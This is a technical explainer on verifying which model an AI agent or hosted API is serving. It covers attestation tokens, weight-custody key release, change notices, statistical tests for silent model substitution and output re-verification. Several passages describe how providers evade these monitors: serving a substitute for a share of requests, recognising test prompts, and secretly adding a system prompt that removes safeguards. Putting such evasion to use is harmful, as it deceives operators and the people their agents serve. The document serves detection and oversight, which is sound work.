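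The profile has no standard field for informing the payment system which tier applies. McGuinness deliberately left it out because the tier is the authorization server's assessment of an attester, and a standard field would make it look like an attested fact. The bank's payment team therefore has to learn the tier from whoever runs the authorization server.

McGuinness also acknowledges that the authorization server cannot detect a violation of the renewal rule from the messages it receives. If a platform replaces the model and keeps presenting the old evidence, the signature, key and expiry date are all still valid. When that evidence expires, a careless or dishonest attester can issue new evidence with the old model's name. The server would need other information to detect either case, such as hardware evidence or tests of the agent's answers.

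Self-attestation is even weaker for agents that run on a user's own computer. The platform attests only that it gave the session to a logged-in account, not to the computer's integrity.

The profile is still one person's proposal. The current version, 00, is dated July 4, 2026 and expires on January 5, 2027. Much of its mechanism comes from a companion draft, McGuinness's *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (2026), which the IETF's site now lists as replaced by a draft with a different name. The profile will presumably need a matching revision, so developers who implement it now should expect changes.

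### How long an outdated description can last

The time during which a token can describe the wrong model depends on two lifetimes. Let *E* be the lifetime of the attester's evidence and *A* the lifetime of an access token. If the operator replaces the model at a time *s* after the attester issued the evidence, and the attester does not renew it early, the agent can use the old evidence for another *E* − *s*. A token that it obtains at the last moment then lasts for a further *A*. The longest possible exposure is

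$$W=(E-s)+A$$

Suppose evidence lasts 24 hours and tokens last one hour. The attester issues evidence at 9:00 on Monday, and the operator replaces the model at 9:01. At 8:59 on Tuesday, the agent presents the old evidence and receives a token that names the old model. The payment system accepts the token until 9:59, almost 25 hours after the swap. An agent that issues 20 refunds an hour could issue about 500 in that time. If the swap came at a random moment in the evidence's lifetime, the maximum time the agent could keep using tokens that name the old model would average 13 hours.

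If the attester renews the evidence immediately after the swap, as the rule requires, only the tokens already in use are out of date, and the last of these expires within an hour. The refund agent would issue about 20 refunds in that time. The authorization server can reduce that number further by revoking the old token, if the payment system checks for revocation before each payment.

Refresh tokens can make the exposure much longer. When an agent uses a refresh token without presenting new evidence, the authorization server copies the model's name from its stored record of the original request. If the agent received a 30-day refresh token just before the swap, it can keep obtaining access tokens that name the old model for 30 days, and the last of them can remain valid for another hour. This can happen even if the attester renews the evidence promptly, because nobody asks the agent for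 it. Some servers also issue a new refresh token at each use, so the old name could persist indefinitely unless they set a final expiry date.

| Arrangement | Longest exposure after a swap |
|---|---|
| 24-hour evidence, one-hour tokens, no early renewal | 25 hours |
| The same, but the attester renews at once | 1 hour |
| Five-minute evidence, 30-minute tokens, no early renewal | 35 minutes |
| 30-day refresh token issued just before the swap, no new evidence at refresh | 30 days and 1 hour |

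The third row uses the lifetimes in McGuinness's worked example. They give a better result than 24-hour evidence, even if the attester doesn't renew early, because the evidence expires sooner. But the profile also allows a second way of carrying the evidence, for which some attesters set lifetimes of hours or days. With that method, the agent also proves for each request that it holds a particular key, but this doesn't show that the attester has checked the agent recently.

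McGuinness recommends short-lived evidence, fresh evidence at every refresh, and access tokens with lifetimes that are short compared with the time between model upgrades. For the refund agent, requiring fresh evidence at every refresh matters most because it removes the 30-day case, whereas cutting the access token's lifetime from an hour to ten minutes saves only 50 minutes.

All these figures depend on the attester reporting the new model once the old evidence expires. If it keeps reporting the old one, by mistake or on purpose, shorter evidence lifetimes make no difference.

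When an agent creates a sub-agent, the sub-agent presents its own evidence, but the authorization server copies the parent's entry unchanged from the parent's token. If the parent's model has changed since that token was issued, the new token describes the parent incorrectly. A bank that relies on the parent's judgment should also ask for the parent's current evidence.

### Withholding the key to the weights

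The methods so far give the bank information and let it decide what to do. Another approach stops a changed runtime from using the approved model. The developer encrypts the weights, and a separate service, called a key broker, releases the decryption key only to a machine with approved measurements.

A *Weight Custody Manifest* (WCM) is a proposed format for the rules for release. Imran Siddique describes it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, published on September 23, 2026. In his example, a company wants to run a confidential model on its own machines, close to its sensitive records, while the model's developer wants only approved software to access the weights. The manifest identifies the weights, lists the accepted measurements of the serving software and specifies the hardware evidence the machine must provide. The developer and the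 custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it.

When the server starts, it answers a challenge from the broker with a temporary public key and attestation evidence, including evidence from the GPU if the manifest requires it. The broker checks the evidence against the manifest, then encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key so that only the server that produced the evidence can decrypt it.

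If an operator installs a security patch for its serving software, the patched version has a new measurement that the manifest does not list, so the broker does not release the key and the model does not start. The model can start only after the developer and the custodian approve the new measurement and sign a new manifest. This prevents an unapproved change from going live unnoticed, but an operator that installs the patch before obtaining approval will take its agent offline.

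Siddique demonstrated the decision with a small program that released a key for the approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. The evidence was synthetic, the key was a placeholder, and the program loaded no weights and used no protected hardware, so the demonstration shows only that the decision rule works as written. The software passed all 91 of the project's own conformance tests, but these do not cover the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence, and no independent body has certified the results.

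The format also covers changes after start-up. The server must renew its authorisation at set intervals, and if it misses a renewal it must stop answering and erase the key. With hourly renewal, withdrawing approval of a flawed version would stop every server running it within an hour. This depends on a clock that the host cannot turn back and on software that erases the key from memory. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's article, changing a status variable in a Python program does not prove that the key is gone.

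WCM mainly protects the developer's weights and benefits the bank only indirectly. The key broker can keep an altered server from using the approved model, but it cannot stop an operator from connecting the agent to another model that needs no key, so the bank still needs evidence of which model is answering. The developer's protection is also limited, because an approved server with a function for exporting the weights still has that function after attestation.

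### Sending notice of a change

An operator that changes its model could tell the bank through the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework. One organisation, the transmitter, sends signed notices of security events to another, the receiver, which can then restrict access without waiting for a token to expire. Companies use the framework mostly for human users, for example to report that someone's password has been stolen.

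A companion standard, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines eight common types of event. Three report that a session has been established, presented or revoked. The other five report changes to a token's claims, a credential, the strength of a login, a device's compliance or a level of risk. None is specifically for a change of model.

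The token-claims event comes closest to reporting a model change. If the refund agent's token includes its model's name, the transmitter can send a notice that identifies the token, gives the new model's name and, optionally, says when the change took effect. In one of the specification's examples, the transmitter issued the notice 168 seconds after the change took effect. A bank that received such a notice would know which payments to review.

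The other events carry less information. A compliance notice can report only that a device has become compliant or non-compliant, and a risk notice gives a level of low, medium or high with an optional reason. Either could prompt the bank to ask for fresh evidence, but neither has a field for the new model. The most drastic option is to revoke the session, which forces the agent to authenticate again, and to supply new evidence if the authorization server requires it.

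An organisation can also define its own event. *Real-Time Risk Signals for AI Agent Authorization* (Gupta, 2026) defines one for suspicious behaviour. In its invented scenario, an agent that normally reads 15 invoices a minute reads 847 in 12 seconds. The software that runs the agent sends a signed notice to a risk engine, which raises the agent's risk score and deletes any stored permission decisions. The system refuses the agent's next request and locks the agent out about five seconds after detecting the anomaly. An operator could send a "model changed" event through the same channel, containing the old and new digests. The bank's software would have to recognise the event, so the two organisations would need to agree on its name and contents beforehand.

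Work to make different companies' CAEP products compatible is still under way. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), a specification for this was in public review from July 27 to September 25, 2026, with a member vote due to follow.

Polling and caching can both delay the effect of a notice. Some receivers poll for notices, so a bank that polls once a minute may learn of a change up to a minute late. Many systems also reuse a permission decision for a short time to avoid repeating the check. Gupta suggests keeping risk scores for 30 seconds but discarding them as soon as a notice arrives. If the bank didn't discard them, it could keep using an old decision after receiving the notice.

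The greater weakness is that somebody has to send the notice. An honest operator may not know about a change, as when a host compresses the weights without telling them, and an intruder has every reason to block the notice. When no notice arrives, the bank can't tell whether the agent has changed.

### When to renew

The bank can ask for new evidence on a schedule, after a notice of change, or before each operation. Jiang and Wang combine all three methods. They recommend limiting how long evidence remains valid in a session and asking for more when that period ends or when someone detects a relevant change, and they require new evidence before high-impact operations.

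The Omega prototype's timings, 25 seconds from scratch and 0.2 seconds when reusing measurements, give a rough idea of how long attestation takes. The table uses these timings for a refund agent that issues 20 refunds an hour around the clock and changes its configuration twice a week.

| Renewal | Computing time | Longest exposure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour, from scratch | 10 minutes a day | One hour, plus the life of any token issued on the old evidence | A change just after a check |
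| Every minute, from scratch | 10 hours a day | One minute, plus the same | Cost |
| After each notice of change | 50 seconds a week | The delay in delivering the notice, or no limit if none arrives | Depends on the sender |
| Before each refund, from scratch | 3 hours 20 minutes a day | The time between measurement and payment | A 25-second wait for each refund |
| Before each refund, reusing measurements | About 1.6 minutes a day | The same, if the software records every model it loads | Misses a change that the software does not record |

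The last arrangement looks best, but it relies on software that updates the stored digest whenever it loads a different model. If an intruder can replace the model without triggering that update, the agent will keep supplying the old digest. Occasionally recomputing the digest from the weights guards against this.

Contacting the verifier before each refund gives the bank the freshest answer, but if the verifier goes down, the bank has to hold every refund or rely on older evidence. Mihalcea recommends that protocols also support the passport-like arrangement, which puts less load on the verifier and works when the bank cannot reach it.

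A sensible policy for the refund agent would be to collect evidence from scratch every hour, renew it immediately after any notice of change, and run a fresh check before each refund above $100. The hourly check limits the damage if a notice never arrives, and small refunds go through without delay. During a verifier outage, the bank could keep paying small refunds on evidence less than an hour old and hold large ones until the verifier returns.

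## Detecting changes behind a hosted API

If a provider offers no attestation, an operator can still examine the text the API returns, the labels attached to each answer and, from some providers, the log probabilities. These can reveal many changes, in some cases for a few dollars a year, but none of them identifies the weights directly.

### OpenAI's backend labels

The most detailed label is `system_fingerprint`, a field OpenAI returns with answers from its Chat Completions API. OpenAI documents it as an identifier for the backend configuration that served the request, and advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system has changed.

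Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether developers can use the field this way. From March 11 to May 10, 2026, they sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 times each, and collected 69,600 labels. They kept the temperature at 0 and used the same seed, account and IP address throughout, so any variation in the labels came from OpenAI's side.

| Model name requested | Distinct labels | Share of the commonest label |
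|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 77 | 14.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o` | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4.1` | 223 | 7.2% |

Even for the name whose labels varied least, two randomly chosen answers would have different labels more than 80% of the time. A developer who investigated every new label would never finish. The dated versions, which customers treat as fixed, also varied, so none of the six names identified the same system consistently enough to support a security claim.

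The labels show that each model name covered many serving configurations, but not how many of them, if any, had different weights. OpenAI does not publish what goes into the label. A new value could reflect a software patch, a different type of GPU or a new model, and a provider could also change something the label doesn't cover.

The labels did contain some information about the version. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 labels with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, the version OpenAI says it points to, and none with the May or November version. A customer who had recorded each version's labels could probably have noticed if the alias had switched to another version. However, OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer Responses API, so a new agent should not depend on it.

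### Trusted weights or an earlier sample

A black-box test compares answers from the API with a reference sample. The reference can come from a trusted copy of the weights or from the same endpoint at an earlier date.

An operator can check whether the API serves the model it advertises by comparing its outputs with those of a trusted copy. This requires published weights, a machine to run them on and matching sampling settings. Comparing the outputs with an earlier sample from the same API also works for closed models, but it only shows whether the endpoint has changed since the sample was taken, for example on the day the refund agent passed its tests. If a reseller was already serving a cheaper substitute that day, the substitute becomes the reference, and the test won't detect it for as long as the reseller keeps serving it.

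Answers vary even when nothing has changed, so each test needs a threshold for raising an alarm. The *false-positive rate* is how often the test raises an alarm when the model is the same. The test's *power* is how often it detects a real difference. Raising the threshold lowers both.

### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) presents a test that needs only text. In the main experiments, the model continues 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages. The operator collects about ten continuations per passage from the API and the same number from the reference, sampled at temperature 1 and limited to 50 tokens each.

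The software then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. It averages this count, *k*, over pairs within the reference sample, pairs within the API sample and mixed pairs. The test statistic is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}=\bar k_{\text{ref,ref}}+\bar k_{\text{API,API}}-2\,\bar k_{\text{ref,API}}$$

Suppose the reference model answers "issue a refund" twice and the API answers "issue a credit" twice. Two answers from the same source match in all three positions, while an answer from the model and one from the API match in two, so the MMD is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2. If the API had answered "issue a refund" both times, the MMD would be 3 + 3 − 2 × 3 = 0.

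The software can use a *permutation test* to judge whether an MMD value is unusually large. It pools all the answers, shuffles them into two random groups and recomputes the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If the original MMD is larger than 99% of the shuffled values, the operator can raise an alarm with a false-positive rate of about 1%.

With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five open models. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of words. The test could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from the way the model continued Wikipedia passages, because the training affected more than the model's coding. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

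Many APIs return text without marking the tokens, so the software has to compare characters, which makes the test less sensitive. For Llama-3.1 8B, the test still detected four-bit quantisation every time but detected an eight-bit version only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-positive rate.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. These results are two years old and don't show what the companies serve today. Gao and colleagues disclose that their co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Each audit cost less than $1, so repeating one is easy.

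Formatting is the main source of misleading alarms. On one service, every answer lacked the leading space that the reference answers had. The MMD test flagged this service in 100% of trials, and restoring the space reduced that to 21%.

### Ranking an answer among local ones

The team that discovered the missing space was testing its own method. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use a trusted copy of the weights and ask the API each question only once. Zhu and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The procedure has five steps:

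1. The operator picks 100 prompts that look like ordinary user requests.
2. It sends each prompt to the API once and generates 100 answers to the same prompt with the trusted copy.
3. The trusted copy scores every answer. At each position it ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. An answer made up entirely of the copy's first choices scores 0.
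4. For each prompt, the software finds where the API's score falls among the 100 local scores, as a fraction from 0 to 1, and breaks ties at random.
5. It tests whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly.

If the API runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones. A different model tends to land too often at one end or in the middle. To measure the unevenness, the software sorts the *n* fractions, so that *r*₍₁₎ is the smallest, and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

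$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)}-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

With four prompts, the evenly spread fractions 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.02, while 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, all near the top, give 0.61.

Zhu and colleagues also considered a provider that sends only some requests to a substitute. They varied this share from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's power over that range. A test that flagged substitution no more often than it raised false alarms would score about 0.05.

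| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

Neither test was useful against eight-bit versions. The rank-based test did much better, at 0.86 to 0.90, when the provider secretly added a system prompt meant to disable the model's safeguards. That is encouraging for security because removing refusals is usually more dangerous than introducing a small rounding error.

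On live services, the rank-based test flagged Llama-3.2-3B at Nebius and Novita in over 96% of trials. It did not consistently flag Gemma at Nebius or Mistral at Hugging Face. As a control, Zhu and colleagues ran the trusted models on a different type of GPU. The test flagged them in 6% to 9% of trials, close to the intended 5%, so a hardware change alone rarely triggered it.

The test needs only 100 API requests of up to 30 output tokens each. The trusted copy has to generate 10,000 answers, which is practical for a small model on one GPU but expensive for a model that needs a whole server. The test cannot be used on closed models.

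### Tracking log probabilities

Log probabilities show how likely the alternatives were as well as which token the model chose, so a single token of output can reveal a change that would take hundreds of text answers to find. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

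The values fluctuate from one request to the next, so the method compares averages. The operator collects ten responses as a reference and ten more later. If token *i* has the average logprob *a*ᵢ in the reference sample and *b*ᵢ in the later one, and *m* different tokens appear in the two samples, the statistic is

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|a_i-b_i|$$

Suppose two tokens averaged −0.70 and −1.20 at approval and now average −0.75 and −1.05. The absolute differences are 0.05 and 0.15, so their mean, *S*, is 0.10. A permutation test shows whether ordinary fluctuations could produce a value that large.

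To measure how small a change the method can detect, the team built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, training an adapter, deleting some of the weights or adding random noise to them. Each kind of change ranges from barely noticeable to severe. The team applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights.

The results use AUC, the probability that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

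| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The advantage over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the cost difference is very large. Logprob tracking also detected far smaller changes of some kinds. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas Model Equality Testing did so only when half were deleted. The costs use GPT-4.1's prices and assume the operator sends each prompt once an hour, so a fresh sample of ten takes ten hours to collect. Sending ten requests every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

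Adapters were the hardest changes for every method to detect. One step of adapter training changed a small model's weights about 1/3,000 as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter that removes a model's refusals would normally take many more than one step to train, so it should be easier to detect. TinyChange did not include one.

A one-letter prompt also tests very little of the system. If a provider adds a filter for cybersecurity requests, the answer to "x" will probably stay the same. The first token will probably also stay the same if the provider only shortens long answers. An operator that depends on a filter needs to test it with prompts that should trigger it.

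Logprobs are also often unavailable. Only 164 of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Access can also get worse. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which made a one-token test more expensive there.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose customers might expect to know exactly what they are getting. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details about suspected changes, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. In one case at Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a harmless change to the tokenizer.

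None of the suspected changes occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of them, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, returned 129 different backend labels when Ristea and Mavroudis studied it the following spring. The two study periods don't overlap, but the contrast suggests that most new labels do not come with a large change in the model's output.

### Using prompts where two tokens tie

Customers who get only text can look for prompts whose output is unusually sensitive to changes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues call these *border inputs* in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) and define them as prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

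Suppose two tokens have the same score, so the model picks each half the time. A slight change to the weights then raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At temperature 0.001, softmax divides the difference by 0.001, which makes it 10. The favoured token is now e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. Its probability is 99.995%, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers now almost always produces the same one.

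Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and the effects of batching make them common in practice. The same noise that stops customers from comparing answers word for word therefore helps them find border inputs. The method, called B3IT, works as follows:

1. The operator sends many one-token prompts at temperature 0, three times each, and keeps five that produced more than one answer.
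2. It sends each of the five prompts 50 times and records how often each first token appears.
3. At every later check, it sends each of the five prompts three times and compares the new frequencies with the recorded ones.

The comparison uses the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies. If the reference is half A and half B, and all three new answers are A, the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. With two As and one B, it is about 0.17.

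Three answers are too few to judge one prompt, because an unchanged model with an even tie gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. All five prompts would do this in the same check only (1/4)⁵ of the time, or about once in 1,000 checks. The actual rate would be higher, because real ties are often uneven and requests that arrive together may get the same answer.

On TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 with full hourly checks, at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, scored 0.61 for the same money, and reaching 0.88 with it cost $67 a year.

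The search for border inputs succeeded on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The study included only fairly cheap endpoints, so the figure may differ for the most expensive models. The method also failed on OpenAI's open models at Amazon Bedrock, because they reason before answering and Amazon hides the reasoning, so a customer never sees the first token. A border input for one model is rarely a border input for another, so the operator has to repeat the search for each model.

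In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues used the B3IT check, which relies only on a model's answers, to test 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a newer model with 14 billion weights.

### Providers that try to avoid detection

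Together AI announced its change, but a dishonest provider would try to hide one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of hiding a change.

The simplest change is to serve a quantised model. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style could not distinguish eight-bit versions from the originals, and were right about half the time. Benchmarks did little better, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at full precision and 77.84% at eight bits. Asking the model what it is revealed at most its family and developer, and a system prompt could make it claim to be something else.

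A provider can also mix the real model with a substitute. When an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model supplied 20% of the answers, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, the same as its false-positive rate. If an operator collects 250 answers from such a provider, about 50 come from the substitute, and each of those is only slightly unusual.

The provider could also recognise the test, using the genuine model to answer well-known benchmark questions and the substitute for everything else. The cheapest tests are especially easy to recognise because they send requests that few real customers would, such as the letter "x" every hour. The rank-based test is harder to recognise because it uses ordinary requests, but Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider that knows how it works.

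Ristea and Mavroudis suggest dividing the test prompts into a public set, which lets others repeat the check, and a private set that changes over time. If the public prompts show no change but the private ones do, the provider may have adapted to the public set. They also recommend sending the tests from different accounts and locations. An operator could take its private prompts from its past traffic, after removing customers' details, so that the prompts look like normal work.

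An alarm for every mismatch would go off constantly, even with honest providers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at temperature 0 to several API services and to local copies of the same two open models. The services' outputs never exactly matched the local ones. Even in a controlled setting, logprobs differed between software versions and between two types of GPU.

Cai and colleagues concluded that no purely software-based method could reliably detect changes that a determined provider tries to hide. The later tests cost less to run and are more sensitive, but nobody has shown that they can resist deliberate evasion. They are better suited to finding undisclosed updates, faults and careless substitutions. An operator that needs to rule out deliberate concealment needs attestation or a way to check individual outputs against the claimed model.

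### How often an hourly test gives a false alarm

Researchers often use a false-positive rate of 5% or 1%, which is reasonable for a single experiment. An hourly test runs 720 times in 30 days, so at a 1% rate an operator should expect 7.2 false alarms a month from one endpoint.

| False-positive rate per test | False alarms expected in 30 days | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 20 hours |
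| 1% | 7.2 | About 4 days |
| 0.1% | 0.72 | About 6 weeks |
| 0.01% | 0.072 | About 14 months |

An operator with 100 endpoints would get 7.2 false alarms a month even with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per test. False alarms also tend to cluster when consecutive tests share some of their data, as they do when logprob tracking adds one new response an hour.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often endpoints change and on the test's false-positive rate. The logprob study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. An hourly test with a 1% false-positive rate would give about 88 false alarms a year, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real even if the test caught every change. At 0.01%, it would give about 0.88 false alarms a year, and roughly half of all alarms would be real. The B3IT trial found more changes, about 2.4 per endpoint per year, but it used different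 endpoints and a different rule.

The stricter threshold makes the test less sensitive. Suppose the test statistic follows a bell curve and a change shifts it by three standard deviations. A 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold at 2.33 standard deviations, and the test detects the change 75% of the time. At 0.01%, the threshold is 3.72, and the test detects the change only 24% of the time. The operator would need slightly more than twice as many samples to get back to 75%.

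How much this matters depends on how long the change lasts. If the operator draws fresh samples every hour and compares them with a fixed reference, a 24% chance of detection per test gives a 93% chance of detection within ten hours, as long as the tests are independent. The stricter threshold therefore delays detection of a permanent model change by a few hours. A substitution that lasts for one busy hour is tested only once and will usually go undetected.

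Testing again after an alarm is often a better compromise. If the operator uses a 1% threshold and repeats the test with new samples after each alarm, both tests will give a false alarm 0.01% of the time. They will both detect the three-standard-deviation change 56% of the time, compared with 24% for one strict test. This adds about seven tests a month. Unusually heavy traffic could affect both tests if they run close together, so waiting a few hours before the second is worthwhile.

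The logprob study used a far stricter rule for its live monitoring. Each hour, it compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. It reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. On the bell-curve assumption, this rule would detect a shift of ten standard deviations only about 2% of the time. The strictness made sense because the researchers had no way to confirm most changes, but the count of 37 probably leaves out many small ones. The rule found no changes at OpenAI, but it could have missed smaller or more gradual ones there.

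Comparing each day with the previous one can miss a gradual change. If a provider moves its customers to a new model over several weeks, no two neighbouring days will differ much. Comparison with a fixed sample from the day of approval would reveal the total change, so an operator should keep such a sample even if it also compares recent days.

### Choosing a test

The choice depends mainly on what the API returns and whether the weights are public.

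| What the operator has | Suitable test | Approximate cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | Logprob tracking | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | Filters, and changes that appear only later in an answer |
| Text only, with border inputs | B3IT | $2.20 a year for a full check every hour | The same |
| Text only, without border inputs | Model Equality Testing against an earlier sample | Under $1 per test for a cheap model | Eight-bit quantisation, and substitutes that supply few of the answers |
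| Published weights and a GPU | The rank-based test | 100 API requests and 10,000 local answers | Eight-bit quantisation |

For most agents, the time engineers spend on false alarms matters more than the price of the requests, since even B3IT costs less in a year than a few minutes of an engineer's time. An operator with access to logprobs could run the hourly test on all its endpoints and run the longer tests only on those that raise an alarm. If the model's weights are public, it also makes sense to run the rank-based test once before approval, because hourly comparisons with an earlier sample cannot show whether the provider was serving the right model in the first place.

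The refund agent also needs its own tests, because a test that uses a single letter or a Wikipedia passage doesn't show whether the agent still refuses a fraudulent refund or calls the right tool. The operator could keep 50 typical requests, including some that the agent should refuse and some that a filter should block, and run them once a week and after every alarm. Each test would cost more than a B3IT test, but together they would cover the behaviour that the approval was about.

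## Checking outputs against the claimed model

Black-box tests evaluate many of a provider's answers together, and a determined provider can evade them. If the provider cooperates, a verifier can check whether the claimed model would have given a particular answer to a particular request. The verifier either repeats part of the computation with a trusted copy of the weights or checks a mathematical proof from the provider. With a closed model, only the provider or an auditor it trusts with the weights can repeat the computation.

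### Why rerunning a request is not enough

The simplest check is to run the same request on the trusted copy and compare the two answers word for word. This works if both sides use identical hardware and deterministic software. Otherwise, a single rounding difference can make an honest provider's answer diverge from the verifier's.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by having the verifier score the provider's answer instead of generating its own. The verifier gives the prompt and finished answer to the trusted copy, which computes next-token scores at every position. A mismatch at the tenth token does not affect the check of the eleventh, because the trusted copy continues from the provider's text. Scoring a finished answer is also three to five times faster than generating one, because the GPU can process all the positions at once.

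### Token-DiFR step by step

Above temperature zero, the provider draws each token at random, so the verifier has to reproduce the draw. vLLM and most other modern serving software add random noise to every token's score and pick the token with the highest total. The seed determines the noise. Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference", uses this as follows:

1. The operator sends a seed with the request, and the provider generates its noise from that seed.
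2. The provider picks the token with the highest total at each step until the answer is complete.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through the trusted copy to recompute the scores.
4. It recreates the noise from the seed and works out which token it would have picked at each position.
5. It measures how far the provider's token fell short of that choice, and averages the shortfall over many tokens.
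6. It raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold.

If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and noise *g*ᵢ, the temperature is *T*, and the provider returned token *t*, the shortfall is

$$\delta=\max_i\,(z_i+Tg_i)-(z_t+Tg_t)$$

Suppose the refund agent's model gives "refund" a score of 2.0 and "credit" a score of 1.5. At temperature 1, the seed adds noise of 0.1 to "refund" and 0.9 to "credit", for totals of 2.1 and 2.4, so the verifier expects "credit". The shortfall is 0 if the provider returned "credit" and 0.3 if it returned "refund". A rounding error of 0.01 could not account for the 0.3 shortfall. Such an error changes the choice only when two totals are almost equal, and the shortfall is then tiny. A different model produces larger and more frequent shortfalls.

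Some sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. If the provider returns a token that the verifier would have excluded, the shortfall is infinite, so the software caps it to prevent one token from dominating the average. The verifier sets the threshold by scoring answers from honest runs on trusted machines.

### What Token-DiFR detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of its tokens exactly matched the verifier's. The team then changed the provider's settings one at a time. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The scores are AUC values that count only thresholds with a false-positive rate of at most 1%, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column covers a companion method that compares the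 model's internal values.

| Alteration | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.977 with 300 tokens, 1.000 with 1,000 | 0.985 with 2 tokens, 1.000 with 4 |
| Cache of earlier results at 8 bits | 0.930 with 3,000 tokens, 1.000 with 10,000 | 0.929 with 8 tokens, 0.998 with 16 |
| Wrong seed | 0.998 with 100 tokens | 0.51 with 16 tokens |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 with 10,000 tokens | 0.51 with 16 tokens |

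All of these figures come from the team's own preprint. Its headline result, an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, is higher than the figure in the table because it is calculated without a limit on false alarms.

Token-DiFR missed the temperature change because the honest runs came from several GPU setups, and the verifier had to tolerate the differences between them. When the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, it could detect even this change from a few thousand tokens.

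The results depend heavily on which runs are chosen as honest. Qwen3-30B-A3B at full precision had an average shortfall of 0.06 running on Hugging Face's software, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit version on vLLM. A verifier that expected vLLM could therefore suspect an honest provider that used different software. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this model and argue that users must decide which differences they will accept. The refund agent's operator could name the serving software in its contract.

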